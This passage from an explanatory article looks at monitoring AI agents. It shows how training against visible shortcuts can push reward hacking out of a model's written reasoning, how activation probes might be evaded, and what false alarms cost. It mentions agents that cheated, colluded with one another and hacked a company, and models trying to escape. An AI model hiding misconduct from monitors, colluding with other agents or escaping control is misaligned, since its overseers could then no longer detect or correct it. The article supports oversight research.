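In an invented example, a model takes 1,000 improper shortcuts on a set of tasks, and 900 of them appear in its written reasoning. Its developers then penalize every shortcut that appears there. After training, the model takes 700 shortcuts on the same tasks, and 400 appear in its reasoning, so the number missing from its reasoning has risen from 100 to 300.

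A monitor that relied on the model mentioning its shortcuts could catch at most 90% of them before the training and 57% after. Its alarms would fall by more than half even though shortcuts fell by only 30%, so the company could easily overestimate how much the model's behavior had improved.

Some kinds of training on reasoning may be safer than others. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion argues that the most dangerous combination is rewarding a model for completing a task while penalizing visible cheating, because hidden cheating then gets the most reward. Rewarding only clear reasoning in a separate phase of training would avoid that conflict. The commenter has not tested these claims.

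Probes might have the same weakness, since a model could learn to misbehave without producing the activations that a probe recognizes. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* proposes studying whether probe scores could be useful in training, and lists as an open question whether they would remain robust. A company that trains a model on one monitor's scores could keep another monitor out of training and use it to check whether misconduct has really fallen.

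### Is monitoring practical when most alarms are false?

People who followed the Hugging Face incident disagree about this. One commenter in the LessWrong discussion imagines an employee who handles alarms from hundreds or thousands of agents and sees only AI-written summaries of their work. Agents often look at unrelated material during long tasks, so the employee might not be surprised by an alarm about an agent opening a Hugging Face account. The commenter thinks good monitoring of reasoning would have caught the July attack, but worries that companies will miss similar attacks in future unless they hire tens of people to read transcripts and handle alarms.

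METR's investigation suggests how expensive careful reading can be. It used roughly $400,000 of computing credits on about 1,300 transcripts and the messages between agents, or around $300 per transcript. Investigating 10,000 alarms a day at that price would cost $3 million a day.

In *OpenAI shares some alignment problems*, Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes OpenAI's safeguards but does not accept catching models' constant attempts to escape as a medium- or long-term solution. Better precision in monitoring would not answer his objection, which is about how the models behave.

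Another commenter on LessWrong is more optimistic and expects that an LLM told to look for egregious behavior could flag it without raising many false alarms. The commenter argues that anyone who understood the task and read one of these transcripts would see an agent cheating, coordinating with other cheating agents and hacking a company.

Most alarms also don't need an investigation like METR's. Suppose a stronger LLM rereads the roughly 10,000 transcripts that the monitor flags each day, including all ten bad ones. If it confirms 90% of the true alarms and 1% of the false ones, people would have to review nine true alarms and about 100 false ones a day, a precision of about 8%. Five full-time reviewers could handle these at 20 minutes per alarm.

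If the stronger LLM made many of the same mistakes as the monitor and confirmed 20% of the false alarms, people would receive about 2,000 of them a day, enough work for 84 reviewers. Whether automated review makes monitoring practical therefore depends heavily on how often both models misjudge the same transcripts.

By November 2026, OpenAI was monitoring most uses of its models, including all internal uses that involve tools, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). Its most severe alarms alert staff at any hour. If staff cannot conclusively show within 30 minutes that such an alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

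This rule is cautious, but it can work only if severe alarms are uncommon. One team that spent the full 30 minutes on each alarm could handle 48 a day. With ten million transcripts a day, the false-positive rate for these alarms would have to be below about one in 200,000.
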